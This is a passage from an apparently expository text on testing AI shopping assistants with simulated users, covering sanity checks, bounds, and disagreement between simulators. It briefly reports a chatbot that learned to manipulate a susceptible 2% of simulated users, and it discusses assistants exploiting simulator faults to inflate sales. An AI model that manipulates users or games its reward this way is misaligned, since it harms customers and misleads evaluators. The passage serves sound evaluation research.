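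The system may also adapt to its users during the study. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that reminders to sleep on a short-video app increased late-night use by 14.75%. Luo attributes the increase to the recommender, which learned to show more of the promoted content after the reminders revealed high demand for it. A developer who calibrated simulated users to watch 14.75% more after a reminder would be treating the recommender's behavior as the users' own. With chatbots, outsiders may not know when the system has changed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) studied only the first 48 hours of reactions to GPT-5 because OpenAI often updated the model without saying so.

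The effect of removing a feature doesn't necessarily show the effect of adding it. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes an experiment in which switching people to the algorithmic feed made their policy priorities more conservative, while switching others back to a chronological feed had little effect. A simulator calibrated only on the second group might have wrongly predicted that introducing the algorithmic feed would have little effect too.

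### Checks that need no new human data

Some responses are implausible enough to reject without an experiment. A tester can check four rules:

- Stronger pressure should not have an unlimited effect. After enough of it, additional pressure should achieve little or drive users away.
- Meaningless text should not persuade.
- Repetition should wear off, so the twentieth identical message should add less than the second.
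- Different users should differ. If a cautious retiree and an impulsive student always yield to the same messages, the simulator is probably ignoring their descriptions.

The second rule should apply only when the choice is clear, because Luguri and Strahilevitz's test of a double negative showed that confusing text can change what people choose. A rule that users always resist after a warning would be wrong. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an experiment with more than 1,700 people on an imitation streaming site, in which manipulative designs worked even on participants told to protect their privacy.

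A few hand-written tests are unlikely to find the worst violations. A program can search for them much as a training algorithm would. To test the second rule, it generates strings of unrelated words, shows each to simulated customers, and compares their purchases with those of customers who saw no message. It keeps the strings with the largest effects, makes small changes to them, and repeats. People should confirm that the final strings are meaningless, because the search may have found a good argument.

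The tester must then try the highest-scoring strings on new simulated customers. Suppose 40% of customers buy without any message, and the program tries 1,000 useless strings on 20 customers each. One or two strings will get at least 15 purchases out of 20 by luck alone. If a string still gets 75% of 500 new customers to buy, the simulator has a real fault that a trained assistant could exploit.

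Passing these checks shows only that the search found none of the absurdities it looked for. Simulated customers who ignore every message would satisfy the first three rules, and the fourth too if their tastes differed, but they would make any manipulative assistant look harmless. The shop's 12% and 60% simulators could both pass, even though they make opposite predictions about whether pressure works.

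### Bounds instead of predictions

When the data can't determine a response, a developer can calculate the range of results that remain possible. Suppose a purchase earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. The log covers 90% of the new assistant's actions, which earn 0.10 on average. The other 10% are pressure messages that no customer has received. If none of them leads to a purchase, the assistant's average is

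0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09.

If all of them do, it is

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

The true value lies between 0.09 and 0.19 if customers respond to the covered actions as they did in the log. A simulator that predicts purchases after 60% of the pressure messages would give 0.15, which looks more precise but depends on the untested 60% figure.

An experiment can narrow the range without measuring the response exactly. If it shows that at most 30% of customers buy after a pressure message, the upper limit falls to 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12. An old assistant that earns 0.13 is then better than the new one, whatever the exact response. Without the experiment, the shop couldn't tell which was better. The 30% cap has to allow for sampling error. For example, if 21 of 100 participants buy, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 30%. The cap also has to hold for the shop's own customers,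 which the experiments in three countries suggest is a strong assumption.

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's data, 37% of the aggressive group accepted and 11% quit. If everyone had stayed to the end, the acceptance rate would have been between 37% and 48%.

Bounds become much less useful in long conversations. If each turn has an independent 10% chance of an action outside the log, only 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 35% of ten-turn conversations stay within it. If those conversations have an average value of 0.10, the assistant's average value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.69. Bounds on sales are also weak evidence about harm, since a customer may buy the shoes and regret it. The shop would need separate bounds on how many customers its messages mislead.

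### When several simulators disagree

Developers can detect some simulator errors before experimenting with people by running the same assistant with several simulators. The shop's two simulators differ by 48 points on the pressure message, so at least one must be badly wrong about it, and an experiment with people would be most valuable there. Until that experiment is run, the developer can keep the assistant from using messages on which the simulators disagree widely.

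Agreement is much weaker evidence. Each simulator's error can be split into a part that all of them share and a part of its own:

error of simulator *i* = *b* + *e<sub>i</sub>*.

The disagreement between simulators depends only on the *e<sub>i</sub>*. If *b* is 20 points and the individual errors are about 2 points, the simulators will give similar answers that are all wrong by roughly 20 points. Averaging more simulators reduces the effect of the individual errors but leaves *b* unchanged.

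Simulators that are all language models are likely to share errors. Language models agreed with one another more than with people about which arguments were persuasive. If they all receive a shop's page as plain text, none of them can overlook a fee in small gray print, and they may all predict that hiding it there has no effect. Adding a simulator calibrated on experiments such as StubHub's would help more than adding another language model. A developer can also include a deliberately gullible simulator and a deliberately skeptical one, though real customers' responses could still fall outside the range between them.

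### Showing danger and showing safety

How much of this evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. One plausible simulated population and one training run are enough to show that a training method can produce manipulation. For example, the chatbot that learned to target a susceptible 2% of its simulated users is a reason to distrust its training method, even if we don't know what share of real users are susceptible.

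To show that a policy is safe for real people, a researcher has to rule out serious harm across all the people and situations it will encounter. If the simulator fails to reproduce even one bad user response, that conclusion can be false. If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, a random sample of 50 people has a 36% chance of including none of them.

Rarer harms require much larger samples. If a policy harms a share *p* of users, the probability of seeing no harm among *n* randomly chosen people is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, a researcher must observe about 3,000 people and find no harm. Even then, a service with ten million users could be harming nearly 10,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the researcher recognizes harm when it occurs, which may be hard because most of Sabour and colleagues' participants considered the manipulative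 chatbot helpful.

Running 3,000 simulated sessions is easy, but it can't replace data from real users. More sessions give a more precise estimate of how often the policy harms simulated users, but the main uncertainty is whether real users would react the same way.

A developer can reduce the evidence needed by restricting what the policy does. If the shop's assistant can mention stock levels only when they come directly from the inventory, nobody has to predict how customers react to false ones. Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model attempts manipulation separately from whether it succeeds. Counting attempts doesn't require a theory of how people respond, but their automated judge looked for only eight kinds of cue, and they had validated it only on conversations about public policy. A claim that the policy is safe still depends on how people respond to tactics outside such a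 list.
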